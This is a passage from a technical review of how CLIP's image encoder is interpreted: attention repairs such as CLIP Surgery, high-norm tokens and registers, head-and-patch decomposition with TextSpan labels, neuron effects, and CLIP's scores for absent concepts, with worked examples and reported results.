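A patch's value vector usually has its largest dot product with itself, followed by the value vectors of similar patches. A patch showing a heron therefore gathers information mostly from the heron.

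The second part is an additional path through the later layers. Using the new attention in several layers of the ordinary path disrupts the encoder, because each layer then receives inputs unlike those it had in training. CLIP Surgery instead lets the original path run unchanged and collects the outputs of the new attention separately, starting at layer d = 7:

x̂ᵈ⁺¹ = xᵈ + A(xᵈ)

x̂ⁱ⁺¹ = x̂ⁱ + A(xⁱ) for i > d

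Here xⁱ are the original tokens at layer i, A is the new attention, and x̂ are the tokens of the second path, which are used to compute the map.

The second path leaves out the MLP blocks, which Li and colleagues call feed-forward networks. They projected each block's output for the class token and compared it with the labels present in the image. The last MLP block's output had a cosine of only 0.123 with those labels, well below CLIP's usual score for absent labels. They concluded that MLP blocks move the features away from the correct labels. A low cosine for one block doesn't prove this, since a block can also help by cancelling part of what earlier layers added. The ablation below is better evidence that the map improves without the MLP blocks.

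The third part subtracts what all the classes have in common. Li and colleagues describe the calculation dimension by dimension, but for unit-length vectors it reduces to

Sⱼ꜀ = pⱼ · t꜀ − Σₖ wₖ (pⱼ · tₖ)

The first term is the similarity of patch j to class c. The second is the patch's weighted average similarity to all the classes. The weights wₖ add up to one and are larger for classes with higher CLIP scores, but in practice they are almost equal. With the published setting, a class that scores 0.30 gets only 1.2 times the weight of one that scores 0.20.

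An invented example with equal weights shows the effect on a patch of the heron's neck and a noisy patch of sky.

| | Neck | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "heron" | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Similarity to "reeds" | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Similarity to "boat" | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| "Heron" minus average | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On the "heron" map, the sky patch scores higher than the neck patch before the subtraction and lower afterwards. The subtraction takes the same amount from every label's score at a given patch, so it never changes which label fits that patch best. It therefore doesn't change the output of a segmenter that gives each patch its best label. When there is only one phrase, CLIP Surgery subtracts the similarity to the empty string instead.

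Averaged over the five encoders, CLIP Surgery improved on the raw similarity map by 22.11 mIoU points on COCO 2017, 24.67 on Pascal Context, 34.96 on ImageNet-S50 and 35.95 on VOC 2012. The score contrast became positive in every combination. But the baseline was very weak, with the raw maps of all five encoders scoring between 17.2 and 18.1 on VOC 2012. In the 2022 paper, which has nearly identical baselines, Li and colleagues chose the threshold that best fitted the outline in each image. If the map is reversed, the best mask may cover the whole image, and its score is then the object's share of the area. This would explain why such different encoders scored almost the same.

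An ablation on Pascal Context with ViT-B/16 shows which changes mattered:

| Version | Score contrast |
|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | −16.7 |
| New attention in the last layer only | 29.1 |
| New attention in several layers, no second path | −7.7 |
| Second path with attention and MLP blocks | 32.3 |
| Second path with MLP blocks only | −4.3 |
| Second path with attention only | 34.3 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the attention in the last layer. In a separate comparison, the two changes to the architecture raised mIoU from 15.8 to 43.5, and subtracting the common features added another 2.8 points.

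A later paper, *What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026), reports a result that doesn't fit the diagnosis. Khan and Lee compared final patch tokens with text without changing CLIP's attention, and averaged the maps of 25 slightly shifted copies of each image. The hottest point fell on the object in 77.5% of ImageNet-S images, against 57.5% for CLIP Surgery in their table. Averaging over shifts could remove isolated spots, but it is hard to see how it would correct a reversed map. They also used the projected token of the word itself instead of CLIP's usual text embedding, which comes from a marker at the end of the text. That may be why their maps were not reversed, but they didn't test the two changes separately.

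### High-norm tokens

Some patch tokens no longer describe their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that a small share of the tokens in many vision transformers have an unusually large norm (vector length). In the largest version of DINOv2, DINO's successor, most tokens had norms below 100, but 2.4% had norms above 150. They emerged around the middle layers, mostly in uniform areas such as plain background, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours.

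Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens from DINOv2 to find out what information they contained.

| Accuracy from one token | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet class of the image | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in OpenCLIP's Base model. The image's class could be predicted with 69.5% accuracy from a high-norm token (one whose vector is unusually long), compared with 59.2% from an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues had linked the effect in DINOv2 to large models, but OpenCLIP's Base model had at least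 as many high-norm tokens as its much larger Huge model.

A high-norm token spoils a similarity map because of its content. Its length has no direct effect, since cosine similarity divides by it. If a patch of sky stores a summary of the whole photograph, it may match "heron", "reeds" and "water", and so appear bright on all three maps. This resembles the noise that Li and colleagues found with the empty string, although they didn't check the norms of the tokens involved. High-norm tokens also receive much of the class token's attention. They stretch the brightness scale of a raw attention map, which makes the other patches too dark to tell apart. However, Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in the attention maps of one DINOv2 model where the tokens had ordinary norms, so high norms don't explain every bright spot.

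Darcet and colleagues give the network somewhere else to store information by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they used four. Registers have to be present during training, so they can't fix a model that has already been trained. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that registers also removed the high-norm patches that appeared in a model with 7 billion parameters.

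Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, added a register to models that had already been trained. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they traced the high norms to fewer than ten neurons in an MLP block, which were strongly active wherever a high-norm token was about to form. They appended an empty token to the input, copied each neuron's highest activation to it, and set the neuron to zero at every other token. The large norm then formed in the extra token, and the image patches kept their own content.

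Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off lowered it by about 20%, so the model evidently depends on the stored information. The extra register raised the mIoU of OpenCLIP's raw attention maps from 34.7 to 40.0, but pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. Other methods overwrite the affected tokens with values from their neighbours, for example with a median filter. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) does this at the next-to-last layer because replacing the tokens at earlier layers made results worse.

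Registers help CLIP-style models less than they help DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues tested both with an algorithm that finds objects from patch features without labels. On VOC 2007, trained registers raised its success rate from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but lowered it from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP. Jiang and colleagues' register likewise added 21.6 points for DINOv2 and 0.1 for OpenCLIP. High-norm tokens are therefore unlikely to be the main reason CLIP's patch features locate objects badly.

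### The same repair in segmentation

Researchers who wanted to use CLIP for image segmentation arrived at similar changes to attention. In open-vocabulary segmentation, the user supplies a list of names and the model assigns one to every pixel. A training-free method uses CLIP's existing weights and gives each patch the name whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the patch's embedding.

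MaskCLIP (2022) drops the weighted sum in the last layer, so each patch keeps only its own value vector. SCLIP replaces query-key attention with query-query and key-key attention, and GEM (2023) combines query-query, key-key and value-value attention. ClearCLIP uses query-query attention and also removes the last layer's MLP block and residual connection. In all these methods, patches gather information mainly from themselves and from patches like them. For ViT-B/16, Zhang and colleagues list mIoU scores, averaged over eight benchmarks, of 10.1 for unmodified CLIP, 27.9 for MaskCLIP and 38.1 for ClearCLIP. *Refining Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Regional Semantics and Visual Prototypes* (2026) lists CLIP Surgery at 31.4 on the Cityscapes street scenes, against 6.5 for raw CLIP.

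CorrCLIP, from Zhang and colleagues, uses other models to determine CLIP's attention. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines regions without naming them, determines which patches may attend to each other. DINO's features determine the attention weights within each region. CLIP supplies the value vectors, and a class token for each region adds information about the region as a whole. CorrCLIP then gives every patch in a region the label that most of its patches received. It raised the best average on the eight benchmarks from 48.6 to 53.6.

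The strongest training-free segmenter as of October 2026 appears to be its successor, *CorrCLIPv2* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues point out that restricting attention in the last layer can't undo the mixing in earlier layers, so the features of a cat in a dark cage may still be closer to "fence" than to "cat". CorrCLIPv2 therefore uses a self-supervised model to find similar-looking objects in a large collection of unlabelled images, and averages their CLIP features. Zhang and colleagues report the best results so far on ten benchmarks, and better results than fully supervised open-vocabulary methods across 22 further datasets. Such rankings depend partly on tuning. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) criticizes recent training-free methods for choosing separate settings for each dataset, and reports an average score of 44.0 without doing so.

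### Whether a repaired map still explains CLIP

Li and colleagues present CLIP Surgery as an explanation of the original CLIP because it involves no training and no additional model. It uses CLIP's weights but performs a different calculation. The second path computes attention from values alone, which CLIP never does, and it sends nothing back to the class token, so removing it would leave every CLIP score unchanged. The subtraction step moves the map further from the score, because adding "stork" to the list of classes changes the map for "heron" but not its CLIP score.

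Leaving CLIP's weights unchanged isn't enough to make a similarity map an explanation of the model's score. RCLIP also uses the original weights, but its map is the exact opposite of the raw similarity map. If using the original weights were enough, both maps would explain the same score.

When the raw similarity map highlights the background instead of the object, it shows that the final patch tokens, which CLIP does not use, are a poor guide to where things are, not that CLIP associates the text with the background.

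Most of the evidence for CLIP Surgery is that its maps overlap well with object outlines, which can't establish that they faithfully show what CLIP used to make its prediction. CLIP recognized the water ouzel from its surroundings, so a map that marked only the bird would have a higher mIoU but hide the reason for the prediction. The risk of hiding the reason is greater with CorrCLIPv2, because a separate model draws the outline and the label depends partly on other photographs.

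CLIP Surgery does have a basis in CLIP's computation. In the last layer, the class token takes a weighted sum of the patches' value vectors, so a patch whose value vector points towards "heron" can raise the image's score for "heron". The map shows roughly which patches could raise the score. How much each patch actually contributes also depends on the weight the class token gives it, and CLIP Surgery leaves those weights out.

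## Splitting the image embedding by attention head and patch

Gandelsman and colleagues include the attention weights that CLIP Surgery leaves out. Their method splits CLIP's original image embedding into one vector for each combination of patch, attention head and layer, then compares each vector with the text. It needs no gradients or masking and leaves the model unchanged.

### From layers to heads and patches

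Each layer adds its output to the class token, so the final class token is its starting value plus everything the layers added. The final projection P is linear, which means that projecting the total gives the same result as projecting each part and adding up. The image embedding u is therefore

u = P z⁰ + Σₗ P aˡ + Σₗ P mˡ

where z⁰ is the class token's starting value, aˡ is what the attention heads of layer l add to the class token, and mˡ is what the MLP block of that layer adds.

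The attention term splits further. Each head adds together transformed tokens, using its attention weights, and the layer adds together the results of its heads:

aˡ = Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢˡʰ Wˡʰ zᵢˡ⁻¹

Here αᵢˡʰ is the weight that the class token gives to token i in head h, zᵢˡ⁻¹ is that token as it enters the layer, and Wˡʰ combines the matrices the head uses to transform it. The weights come from a softmax, so they depend on the image in a complicated way. But once the model has processed an image, they are fixed numbers, and the rest of the calculation uses only multiplication and addition.

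Projecting each term gives the contribution of patch i through head h of layer l:

c(i, l, h) = P αᵢˡʰ Wˡʰ zᵢˡ⁻¹

This vector lies in the space that images share with text. Its dot product with a text vector t measures how far it moves the image embedding towards the phrase. If t has length 1, the CLIP score is

s(I, t) = (1/‖u‖) × ( Σᵢ,ₗ,ₕ c(i, l, h) · t + r · t )

The remainder r holds the starting class token, the MLP terms, and what the class token contributes by attending to itself. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 256 patches, so the main sum has 98,304 terms.

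These equations leave out layer normalization, which CLIP applies to the class token just before the final projection. It subtracts the mean μ of the token's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned vector γ and adds another, β:

LN(x) = (γ/σ) ⊙ x − (μγ/σ − β)

This step is not linear because μ and σ depend on the whole token. Gandelsman and colleagues record both values while the model processes the image and then treat them as constants. They include the factor γ/σ in P and divide the subtracted part equally among the terms c(i, l, h), so the contributions still add up to the embedding. But removing one contribution would change μ and σ, and therefore all the others, so a contribution is a share of this image's score and not a prediction of the score without that patch. The normalization at the start of each layer is simpler to handle because it only replaces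 zᵢˡ⁻¹ with its normalized version.

### An example with two heads and three patches

Suppose an image has three patches, and the model has one layer with two heads and no remainder. Patch 1 shows a heron, patch 2 shows water, and patch 3 shows reeds. The table gives made-up contributions to the score for "heron", already divided by the length of the embedding.

| | Patch 1 (heron) | Patch 2 (water) | Patch 3 (reeds) | Head total |
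|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Head B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Patch total | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The CLIP score is 0.15. A map of the patch totals marks the reeds as strongly as the heron, although only patch 1 shows the concept. The totals tie because nearly all of head A's contribution comes from the heron and most of head B's comes from the reeds. A map made from head A alone would highlight the heron, and later methods that reweight the heads build on this idea. However, that map would account for only 0.06 of the 0.15.

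### Direct and indirect effects

A contribution c(i, l, h) measures a head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to the class token, passed through the final projection. A head in layer 5, for example, also changes the tokens that all later layers receive. The decomposition counts this indirect effect as part of the later layers' contributions.

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation on three OpenCLIP models to find out which direct effects matter. They replaced a term with its average over the ImageNet validation set, which removes its variation across images, and measured zero-shot accuracy again.

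| Model | Unchanged | MLP terms replaced | MLP and class-token terms replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.29% |

Replacing all the MLP terms reduced accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Replacing the attention terms of every layer except the last four also had little effect, but replacing the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. Most of the direct effect therefore comes from the last four attention layers, and the rest of the analysis focuses on them.

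The model still needs the ablated parts. In these tests, the MLP blocks and early layers ran normally and supplied input to the later layers, and the ablation changed only their direct contribution to the output. Accuracy is also a loose check on the remainder r, because a term that is nearly the same for every image can make up a large part of a CLIP score without helping to tell images apart.

### Labelling heads with text

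Adding up a head's contributions over all patches gives one vector per image. TextSpan, an algorithm from the same paper, looks for phrases that describe how this vector varies. For K images with head outputs c₁ to c_K and average c̄, a set T of descriptions explains the variance

V(T) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ Proj_T(cₖ − c̄) ‖²

where Proj_T keeps only the part of a vector that a combination of the descriptions' text embeddings can reproduce. Finding the best set exactly is impractical, so TextSpan picks one description at a time. It takes the dot product of every candidate with every head output and selects the candidate whose values vary most across the images. It then subtracts that direction from all the outputs and all the remaining candidates, and repeats. Without the subtraction, a head that responds to red would get a list of near-synonyms for red.

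Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. The candidates were 3,498 sentences that ChatGPT wrote as general descriptions of images. A person then read the list of sentences TextSpan chose for each head and decided whether they had a common subject.

| Head in ViT-L/14 | Label | Some of the first descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
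| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geolocation | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| Layer 21, head 6 | None | "thrilling motorsport race", "Urban street fashion" |

A head's label also predicted which images would have similar outputs from that head. When Gandelsman and colleagues searched for an image's nearest neighbours using only a colour head's output, they found images with similar colours. Searching with a counting head's output returned images with the same number of objects.

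To test how much the descriptions captured, they reduced each head's output to what 60 descriptions could reproduce and replaced all other terms with their means. Accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the full model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a head in ViT-L/14 works with vectors of only 64 numbers. Its outputs therefore vary in about 64 dimensions, and 60 different directions cover nearly all of them, whatever those directions mean. Better evidence is that the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than single common words or random directions at every set size from 10 to 60 descriptions.

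The choice of candidate sentences also affects the labels. After a first round, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. A head's list may therefore include five colours partly because there were many to choose from. Many heads received no label. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have a clear role that none of the candidates describes, no coherent role, or a role only in combination with other heads.

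### Removing the location heads

If a head represents location, removing it should make CLIP rely less on backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset is suited to testing this because its images show waterbirds and landbirds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land. CLIP often mistakes a landbird for a waterbird when the background is water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

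Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contribution of each head labelled as geolocation or image location with its mean. As a control, they removed ten random heads and reported the best of five attempts.

| Model | Unchanged | Location heads removed | Ten random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

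For ViT-L/14, accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, and accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 66.2% to 77.8%. Accuracy on the two groups with matching backgrounds changed by a percentage point or less. These results are consistent with the removed heads mainly carrying information about the background.

Results are more mixed in the other models. In ViT-H/14, removing the location heads lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water from 69.8% to 62.3%, so some of the information removed had been useful. In ViT-B/16, the best random trial achieved more than half of the improvement. The labels clearly helped to find the right heads in ViT-L/14, but the effect isn't as large in every CLIP-style model.

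### The token decomposition map

Adding the contributions over layers and heads, but not over patches, gives one vector per patch. Its dot product with the text vector is the patch's value on the token decomposition map. Gandelsman and colleagues then subtract an average map, made from the descriptions of all K classes in ImageNet:

Mᵢ = Σₗ,ₕ c(i, l, h) · t − (1/K) Σₖ Σₗ,ₕ c(i, l, h) · tₖ

The subtraction removes what a patch contributes to every class alike. In the example above, suppose the three patches contribute 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05 to the average class. The map for "heron" changes from 0.06, 0.03 and 0.06 to 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, so the heron stands out. If the reeds raised the score for "heron" but for few other classes, their average contribution would be low and they would stay bright. This would be correct, because the reeds would be part of the reason CLIP scored "heron" above the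 other classes.

CLIP Surgery also subtracts a class average, so its map similarly explains the margin over an average class rather than the score itself. Subtracting the map for one phrase from the map for another shows directly why one label scored higher. For "heron" and "stork", the differences between the maps add up to the difference between the two CLIP scores, apart from the remainder and up to the factor 1/‖u‖.

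The text is used only in the final dot product, so the same contributions can be reused for any number of phrases, whereas gradient methods have to compute a new gradient for each one. For the last layer, the contributions resemble the product of attention weight and gradient that Chefer, Gur and Wolf compute before setting negative values to zero. The main difference is that the gradient also includes the path through the last MLP block.

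A map can also show a single head. For one photograph, the highest-scoring description for head 13 of layer 22, a geolocation head, was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the map for that head and description highlighted the Eiffel Tower. Such maps help check the heads' labels, because a head labelled as responding to triangles should draw on the patches that contain them. The full map, summed over heads, located objects better than the gradient and attention methods in the original comparison.

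### A patch token is not quite a patch

The decomposition shows exactly which token contributed, but less exactly which part of the image did. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, point out that each term refers to a token in the attention head's input, not in the original image. In ViT-L/14, tokens entering the last four layers have already passed through at least 20 layers that mix in information from the rest of the image.

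In the example, the 0.06 from the reeds therefore has two possible explanations. CLIP may treat reeds as evidence for a heron, or an earlier layer may have copied information about the heron into the reeds' token. The decomposition gives the same numbers in both cases. Covering the heron's pixels and repeating the calculation would help tell them apart, because the reeds' contribution would fall sharply in the second case. High-norm tokens are an extreme version of this problem because they carry information about the whole image.

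The map locates objects well enough to show that token positions still carry spatial information in practice. Residual connections help preserve this information because each layer adds to a token without erasing its earlier content. But a bright patch shows where CLIP stored the evidence just before using it, which only approximately matches where the evidence was in the photograph.

### Neurons and second-order effects

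MLP blocks have little direct effect, but they shape what the later attention heads read. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced this influence for single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP block. A neuron's second-order effect is what it contributes through exactly one later attention layer on the way to the output. If neuron n in layer l has activation pᵢ at token i, and adds pᵢ times a fixed vector wₙ to that token, its second-order effect is

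φₙ = Σ_{l′>l} Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ αᵢˡ′ʰ (P Wˡ′ʰ wₙ)

The part in brackets is the same for every image. Only the activations and attention weights change.

Another way to study a neuron is to replace its activation with an average and run the rest of the model. This captures the neuron's whole indirect effect, but many neurons encode the same thing, and later layers can compensate for the loss. Replacing the activations of all neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%. Replacing their second-order effects instead, so that nothing could compensate, left it at 29.6%. The MLP blocks evidently matter far more than their direct effects suggest.

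Each neuron had a large second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and its effect pointed in roughly one direction of the embedding space. A weighted sum of a few text embeddings can therefore describe a neuron. These descriptions often covered unrelated things. One neuron in ViT-B/32 matched both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most included pictures of boats and cars.

Gandelsman and colleagues used these accidental links to make CLIP misclassify images. They looked for words that CLIP's neurons associated with the wrong class, then used a language model and an image generator to create pictures combining those words with an object of the right class. In the most successful case, CLIP labelled 22.7 of 100 dog pictures as deer, averaged over three runs, compared with 3.3 when the words were chosen only for their similarity to the difference between the two class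 names. In the other four tasks, the neuron method succeeded only 5 to 8 times per 100 images.

Neurons can also produce a saliency map. The method selects the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions have the largest absolute dot products with the class name, then averages their activations at each patch. The resulting maps cover more of the object than the token decomposition map, which tends to highlight distinctive parts. However, averaging activations leaves out the attention weights αᵢ, so the values no longer add up to a share of the score. Ignoring the sign of the dot product also includes neurons that push the image away from the class.

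### Other image encoders

The layer-by-layer sum does not work for CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, a type of convolutional network. A ResNet also adds each block's output to a running total, but then sets negative values to zero, so the result is no longer a sum of the early blocks' outputs. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) therefore decomposes only the final step, in which an attention layer pools the image into one vector. It splits the embedding by position, attention head and neuron in the last convolutional block.

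Bu and Gandelsman argue that heads alone are too coarse a unit, because the model has so few that each must represent several concepts. Pairing each neuron with each head gives many more units. They found that a single direction described each pair well. Reducing every pair to one direction kept ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, whereas doing this to whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, and its pairing with one head responded mainly to butterfly patterns on clothing. Some pairs still had several unrelated meanings.

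Image encoders such as DINOv2 have no matching text encoder. Balasubramanian and colleagues split these encoders' output automatically by following the computation backwards from the embedding until they reach a step that isn't linear. They then train a linear map for each component that moves its contribution into CLIP's embedding space, with a penalty to preserve the relative sizes of different features. They checked the translation on DeiT, a classifier whose own class vectors can supply TextSpan labels directly. On average, 18.5% of the descriptions obtained through CLIP exactly matched the direct labels, compared with 8% when all components shared one map. Counting near-matches would raise both figures, but text labels for non-CLIP encoders still deserve caution.

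In these models, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that one component often encoded several features, and that a feature was often spread over several components. They therefore scored each component on each feature by how closely its contribution followed the feature in the complete embedding, which let them rank components without deciding what each head was for. Removing the ten components ranked most specific to location raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on a rebuilt version of Waterbirds from 50.7% to 74.4%, and the five other encoders they tested also improved.

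### Later tests of the head labels

The number of heads with a clear role depends strongly on who judges. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT turn TextSpan's descriptions into one label per head, then checked by hand which descriptions fitted. In the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, 16.6% of the heads had at least three fitting descriptions, compared with 56.2% for its ViT-L/14.

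A year later, *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) used three language models as judges and counted a description only if all three accepted it. Its figures for the same two models add up to 77.1% and 84.4%. The judges agreed well with one of the researchers on 100 descriptions from each of three models, so the difference may lie in the labels. Some labels were easy to fit. Of the ten heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 whose five descriptions all matched, two were labelled "Visual" and one "Creative". Even with some labels this broad, only 17% to 33% of heads across six models had five matching descriptions.

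The same study then disabled heads by setting their attention weights to zero. Unlike the Waterbirds test, this also changes what later layers receive. Disabling the ten consistent heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test with a hundred kinds of object, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Disabling the least consistent heads lowered it only to 65.4%, but there were only about four of them. Disabling equal numbers of randomly chosen other heads, a fairer comparison, also produced much smaller losses. On naming the country where a photograph was taken, disabling only the location heads lowered accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1%, while disabling heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. These differences were smaller in ViT-L/14, perhaps because larger models hold the same information in several heads.

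Other work supports some form of specialization among heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites a separate group that also found letter-reading heads in late layers. *Head Pursuit* (2025) reports that intervening on a few selected heads in the language model of LLaVA, which answers questions about images, disrupted LLaVA's image classification. Some heads can also reduce performance. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025), removing one of the 144 heads in a Base-size CLIP model improved its image and text retrieval by up to 1.2%.

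However, ablation is a limited test of labels. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that it shows that a head matters but not what the head does, and that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them. The same paper describes this mixing of functions as worse in larger models, while both studies of CLIP heads found cleaner labels in larger models. Both findings may hold, because a head with a consistent description could still have several functions. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) adds that researchers have hardly studied how heads interact.

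Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, avoid labels because they found that reading TextSpan's lists takes much work and can be inconclusive. They take Waterbirds images whose background doesn't suit the bird and compare those that CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. They treat the heads that contribute most when CLIP is wrong as background heads, and those that contribute most when it is right as bird heads. They also found a separate representation of the association between bird and background, so a head may encode that herons and reeds occur together rather than encoding either one.

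## Separating the object from its context

If a head has learned that herons and reeds occur together, reeds can raise the score for "heron" in a photograph with no heron. The same can happen with parts of an object. A heron whose beak is hidden in the reeds may still score high for "long beak", because herons have long beaks.

### Scores for absent concepts

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin et al., 2025) measures this kind of concept hallucination. Each test uses two classes and a concept that often appears with the first class and never with the second. One test compares CLIP's scores for "tail" across three groups of images: tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas. If the score reflected whether a tail is visible, the first group would score clearly higher than the other two.

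They ran nine or ten such tests on each of three datasets. For ImageNet, they took outlines of object parts from PartImageNet++. MonumAI has 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as "pointed arch". CUB has photographs of 200 bird species, with concepts such as "black wingtips". The table shows the average scores, which appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

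| Dataset | First class, concept present | First class, concept absent | Second class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept had a higher average score than the images with it. The failure rate on CUB is 0.50, the same as random scores would give.

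Within the first class, the presence of the concept changed the average score by at most 0.17. Changing the class shifted it by 1.38 on MonumAI, 2.88 on CUB and 4.36 on ImageNet. The score for "tail" depended much more on whether the picture showed a cat than on whether it showed a tail. The ImageNet difference is so large partly because its two classes have almost nothing in common, whereas all the MonumAI images show buildings.

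Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison within a class. A part is often missing from a photograph because the photographer stood close to the subject, so the images without the concept include many more close-ups, which they say raises those images' scores. Some of the failures may come from this difference in framing. Erasing a part, such as the tail, from a photograph and scoring the photograph again would avoid this problem, although the editing could leave traces that also affect the score.

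The CUB result is also less certain than it looks. Kazmierczak and colleagues had no outlines for the bird parts, so they used Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. They treated an image as lacking "brown streaks on the chest" if the detector didn't find any. When the detector missed streaks, a high CLIP score was correct but counted as a hallucination. The ImageNet and MonumAI results don't have this problem, and they show nearly the same lack of difference within a class.

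### A test with false captions

CLIP also fails to reject whole objects that are absent from the image. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) paired each of 1,500 test images with one correct caption and 27 altered ones written by GPT-4. In 21 of the altered captions, GPT-4 inserted one to three objects that weren't in the image. These were either random objects, objects common in the dataset, or objects that often appeared together with those in the image. In the other six, GPT-4 removed or changed something.

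OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored the correct caption highest for only 19.0% of the images, compared with 3.6% for random guessing. The best CLIP-style model in the comparison, a SigLIP model with 877 million parameters, reached 39.6%.

The test is strict, since a model fails on an image if it scores even one altered caption above the original. Some of these failures aren't hallucinations, because a caption that only leaves out an object is still true. However, most of the altered captions mention an object that isn't in the image.

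Liu and colleagues then trained CLIP further on about 16,000 images with altered captions of the same kind. They included the altered captions among the wrong answers in the usual loss and added two penalties. One required the correct caption to score higher than every wrong one by a fixed margin. The other required an altered caption to score higher than captions from unrelated images, because it is still partly right. The success rate of ViT-B/32 rose from 14.3% to 82.5%, and it reached 82.0% on images from a dataset they hadn't used for training. GPT-4 wrote the altered captions for both training and testing, so the model may have learned to recognize GPT-4's style of editing as well as the missing objects.

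### Why CLIP rewards what isn't there

Liu and colleagues blame the training data and the training task. Internet captions tend to be short and noisy, and the wrong captions in a batch usually describe completely different images. The model can match a photograph with "a heron in a marsh" instead of "a red bicycle" without detecting whether the beak is visible.

Kazmierczak and colleagues cite another explanation, the modality gap, which they describe as one modality containing more information than the other. Their source, *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024), instead uses the term for the separation of image and text embeddings into different regions of the shared space. It attributes this separation to the difference in information.

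The distinction matters because the gap alone can't easily explain hallucination. Suppose that all image embeddings are shifted away from the text embeddings by the same vector d. The dot product of a shifted image embedding with the text vector is then

(u + d) · t = u · t + d · t

The last term is the same for every image, so apart from small effects of rescaling the vectors to length 1, the shift doesn't change which photograph scores highest for "long beak". Schrodi and colleagues also found that closing the gap after training didn't improve performance. One reason is that the two sets of embeddings are arranged differently. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the researchers ranked each CIFAR-100 class's nearest neighbours among the image embeddings and again among the text embeddings. About half the pairs of neighbours were in a different order in the two rankings, as would be expected if the rankings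 were unrelated.

The difference in information between images and captions is a more plausible cause. A photograph of a heron contains far more detail than its caption, and the image encoder has no access to the caption, so it can't determine whether the caption will mention the beak, the light or the ripples on the water. Training therefore favors encoding what captions usually mention, which is mostly the main object. The caption may be "a heron" whether or not the beak is visible, so training does little to make the encoder distinguish the two cases.

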